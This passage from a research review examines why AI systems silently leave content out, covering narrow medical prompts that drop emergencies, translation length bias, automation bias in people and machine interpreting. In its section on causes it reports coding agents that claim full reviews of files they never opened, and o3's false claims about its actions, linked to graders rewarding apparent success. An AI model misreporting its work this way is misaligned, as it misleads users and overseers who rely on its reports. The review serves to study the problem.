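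Cahyono did not show that the omissions lead to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed whatever the memory contained. This is probably because it filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which someone who has never heard that generators give off carbon monoxide can't do.

### A narrow question that leaves out an emergency

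A model can also leave out a danger when nobody has asked for a short answer. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) takes the idea from an experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

Shin composed 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each combines a lung nodule, which is a small growth, with an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped in the chest that is collapsing a lung. Four models received every description with three different instructions: report all significant findings, provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or report only the nodule and mention nothing else. The measure is

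gap = share of emergencies reported under the open instruction − share reported under the narrow one

and it includes only descriptions in which the model did report the emergency under the open instruction. A model that doesn't recognise a collapsed lung therefore can't add to the gap.

Under the open instruction, all four models reported nearly every emergency. When the request was for a nodule work-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 53% of the emergencies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%, GPT-4o mini 9%, and GPT-4o 8%. Under the strictest instruction, none of the models reported any.

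That last result is weak evidence of a fault, because the models followed the instruction exactly. The work-up result is more worrying, because a doctor who asks about a nodule has not told the model to leave out a collapsing lung. GPT-4o did the requested work-up properly in 88% of cases, so nothing in the report would look wrong.

The breadth of the answer seemed to matter more than the amount of work. In a follow-up with 24 of the descriptions, the models were asked a single question about the nodule and left the emergency out of almost every answer. Those answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for open reports. With three questions, the answers were longer and Haiku reported 88% of the emergencies, but the two OpenAI models still reported none. This partly agrees with Cahyono's finding about length, but it also shows that longer answers are not always more complete.

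Three larger models differed in how often they reported the emergency. GPT-5 never reported it under either narrow instruction, although its figure for the work-up comes from only nine usable pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 83% to 96%, and stayed at 96% when Shin explicitly forbade it to mention anything else. Shin suggests that developers give different weight to following instructions and to reporting dangers, but did not test this. These models are from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

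Shin also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare GPT-4o mini's reports with the original descriptions and look for missing critical findings. Claude identified the emergency in all 24 cases and raised a false alert on 3 of 24 descriptions that had no emergency. A similar open-ended question worked badly on clinical notes, where judges did little better than guessing. This is probably because Shin's descriptions contain a nodule and one finding classed as urgent in any medical text, while a real consultation contains dozens of facts that might or might not belong in the note.

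Other language models judged all of these answers, and the descriptions came from templates. In a pilot with real chest X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but left it out when asked to count ribs. However, the judges disagreed so often about real findings, and the models refused so many of the images, that Shin could not give a reliable rate. Shin also scored only whether an answer mentioned the emergency, not whether it warned the reader that it covered only the nodule.

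### Causes that researchers have tested, and causes they suspect

The best-tested cause is also the dullest: the component that writes the output never received the content. Researchers can test this by changing one part of a system and keeping the rest, as Mansoor and colleagues did when they ran the same Whisper model with and without a speech filter. They found a similar trade-off with Whisper-1. When the app cut the recording at pauses and sent only the segments in which it detected speech, Whisper-1 stopped inventing text on recordings without speech, but its error rate on whispered messages rose from 7.7% to 23.4%. (The cutting itself may account for part of the increase.)

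This explains why the recogniser can't report the gap, but not why the app doesn't. The app's developers could have it print a mark whenever it throws audio away. But the filter also throws away ordinary pauses, and if every pause were marked, readers would soon learn to ignore all the marks.

A second cause is a built-in preference for short outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, demonstrated this for the translation models of the time. Such a model scores a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers the score. Suppose a correct translation has 20 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.7. The whole sentence then scores

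0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

If the model also assigns a probability of one in a thousand to ending the translation before the first word, the empty translation has the highest score, 0.001.

Stahlberg and Byrne built an exact search that finds a model's highest-scoring translation. For more than half of the sentences in a standard English–German test, that translation was empty. The usual search method follows only some of the promising beginnings and misses the empty translation, so users hardly ever saw it, and the quality of the translations depended on this search error.

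The finding is solid, but it comes from older models that learned only from pairs of sentences. Nobody has shown that the same preference causes omissions in today's assistants. Cahyono's answers became short because something in the memory or the question prompted this, and five recent interpreting systems left out very little.

A third possible cause is training that rewards apparent success. Smyth and colleagues offer this as a conjecture about coding agents that leave files unread but report a full review. A grader that reads only the final report can't distinguish a real review from a claimed one. It may even give "I read 175 of 221 files" a lower mark than "I read all 221", in which case training would penalize disclosure. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have taught them the difference between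 doing the work and claiming to have done it, and the problem would appear only later, on long and tedious jobs. Smyth and colleagues say that testing these explanations was beyond the scope of their study.

Some indirect support comes from OpenAI's own account of o3, an earlier model that made false claims about its actions. OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the three later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so whatever that training achieved did not carry over to these tasks. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it, so the false claims don't look like agents rounding up nearly finished work.

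Asking for honesty helped much more in one study than in the other. A one-line request nearly ended silent omissions among Cahyono's assistants. Smyth and colleagues also asked their agents to report how they had scoped the review, but four in five incomplete reviews still misled the reader. The wording and the models differed, but so did what had to be admitted. An assistant can say "I left out some details" and still appear to have finished the job, which it can't do if it says "I did not open 46 files." If gaps go unreported because apparent success is rewarded, the second kind of admission should be harder to get. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a grader that checks the log and one with a grader that reads only the report, and compare what they disclose.

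### Why people miss the gaps too

The person relying on the output often has other evidence, such as a recording or their own memory, but doesn't use it. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of relying on automated output over other information.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight short flights in a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew the aid could miss events or get them wrong, and that the map and gauges were always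 right.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). On six other occasions, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in it is not an obvious explanation. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Similarly, a scribe could improve a clinic's notes overall while the doctors become worse at spotting what it leaves out.

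The comparison with AI has limits in both directions. These were students in a laboratory, with nobody's safety at stake, but they had the correct instruments in front of them the whole time, which is much more than a caption viewer has. Professionals can also act on false alarms. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a related simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then said in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

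Several recent experiments with AI repeat the finding about wrong advice, but not the one about silence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' from 80% to 20%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. That may matter for omissions too, since restoring a missing sentence takes more effort than deleting a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public, says its design could not assess omission errors because participants always saw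 a recommendation.

*MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, suggests that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, and that this becomes more dangerous the more they trust the system. The idea fits the 1999 result well, but it is a theory, not an experimental finding.

People can notice omissions when they know the material and can still check the source. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 written comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Where they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented content. Their comments can't include the gaps they overlooked.

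### The eight cases side by side

The last two columns of the table give one remedy for each case and that remedy's drawback. The tests measured different things, so the rows are not a ranking of the remedies.

| Case | Where content was lost | Signal that existed | Who could notice, and how soon | What found or restored it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live dictation | Speech filter or recogniser | The audio that the app withheld | The speaker, before pressing send | Sending Whisper all the audio cut whispered errors from 51.4% to 10.1% | Stray text on 6 of 10 clips without speech |
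| Long recordings and captions | Speech detector or recogniser | A speaker's lips moving while the caption stays still | Viewers, at once, but without learning the words | A second pass over rejected audio, with other changes, recovered 11 or 12 words per 1,000 | 27 minutes of computing per hour of audio, and 3 to 7 extra words per 1,000 |
| Machine interpreting | Recognition or translation | The original speech | A listener who knows both languages, within a sentence or two | Taking in 5 seconds of audio at a time instead of 2 raised quality ratings | A longer delay |
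| Voice assistants | Turn detection, or the request sent to a tool | Silence, or a detail missing from the confirmation | The caller, within seconds if there is no reply, but perhaps only at the bill if a detail is missing | A step-by-step pipeline replied in every test, the fastest agent in 78% | 10.1 seconds to answer instead of 4.3 |
| Clinical notes | Mostly when a model condenses the transcript | The transcript or recording, until deletion | The doctor, until signing | The doctor's own edits, at an unknown rate | Time to review |
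| A second model checking notes | Any fact absent from the checker's list | The transcript | The doctor, within minutes | Checking listed facts one by one flagged 24.6% of test notes with an omission and 51.7% of real ones | False alarms on 2.7% of clean test notes and 22.4% of real ones |
| Coding agents | Files never opened, or a report too short to cover the work | The log of opened files | The user, as soon as anyone reads the log | Requiring helper agents cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 of 600 | Of those still incomplete, 93.8% misled the reader instead of 80.7% |
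| Automated systems | Length limits, trimmed histories, misdirected errors | Stop reasons and record counts | A program at once, a person sometimes only days later | Reading the week's output as a user would | 30 minutes a week |

The signal column divides the cases better than the type of technology does. With coding agents and cut-off outputs, software already has an exact record of the gap, but nobody passes it on. Doing so would require no better model and raise almost no false alarms. With captions and interpreting, no part of the system holds a list of what the speaker said, so someone has to process the source again to find the gap, which takes time the audience doesn't have. Clinical notes fall in between, because the transcript exists but someone must judge which of its facts mattered.

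Several of the remedies in the table also reduce one kind of error but increase another. Sending more audio recovers quiet words but also adds invented ones, and a more sensitive checker finds more gaps but wrongly flags more notes that are complete. The voice pipeline is less useful than it looks in the table, because Lin and colleagues found that it completed fewer tasks than the agent that sometimes said nothing.

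### Why interpreting machines leave out less than people do

In interpreting, people can leave out more than AI systems do, whereas most of these cases suggest that AI systems leave things out and people fill them in. On the first part of the unscripted interview in Ding's study, people made more major omissions than the machines and averaged 6.9 minor ones, compared with 0.4 for the machines. But the machines made more major distortions of meaning, averaging 12.8, compared with 4.0 for the people.

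Other comparisons that Ding cites had similar results. In one, by Ioannidis, a human interpreter working from English into Greek made 49 errors, mostly omissions, and an AI system made 28. The AI system translated a written transcript, without the interpreter's time pressure. Another comparison found that interpreters leave out more than translators do, and attributed this to limits of working memory, which machines don't share in the same way. Both groups were human, which suggests that the pressure of the task causes much of the omission.

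Machines have a different problem, which often begins with misheard speech. On the prepared speech, Ding and a second rater traced between 62.5% and 87.9% of each system's major errors to speech recognition. On the interview, the share was 18% and 27% for two of the three best systems, which struggled more with following the conversation than with recognising speech, but 83% and 94% for the two weakest. When the recogniser gets a phrase wrong, the translation is usually fluent but wrong, whereas an interpreter who mishears the same phrase can skip it.

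The contrast with dictation and clinical notes probably comes from two features of the test. The audio went straight into each system, with no filter on the user's side to discard quiet speech, and the task was to translate everything. A medical note, a brief answer and a work report all require the model to choose what to include. This explanation would fit Cahyono's finding that most of the loss came with shortening, and Shin's finding that a narrow question can cause an emergency to be left out. But it is inferred from separate experiments, because no study has varied both the filter and the need to select within a single system.

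Machine interpreters sometimes leave things out too. Ding cites a Polish–English comparison in which a speaker corrected themselves mid-sentence. The professional interpreters tidied up the sentence, while the machines' output was incoherent or drastically shortened.
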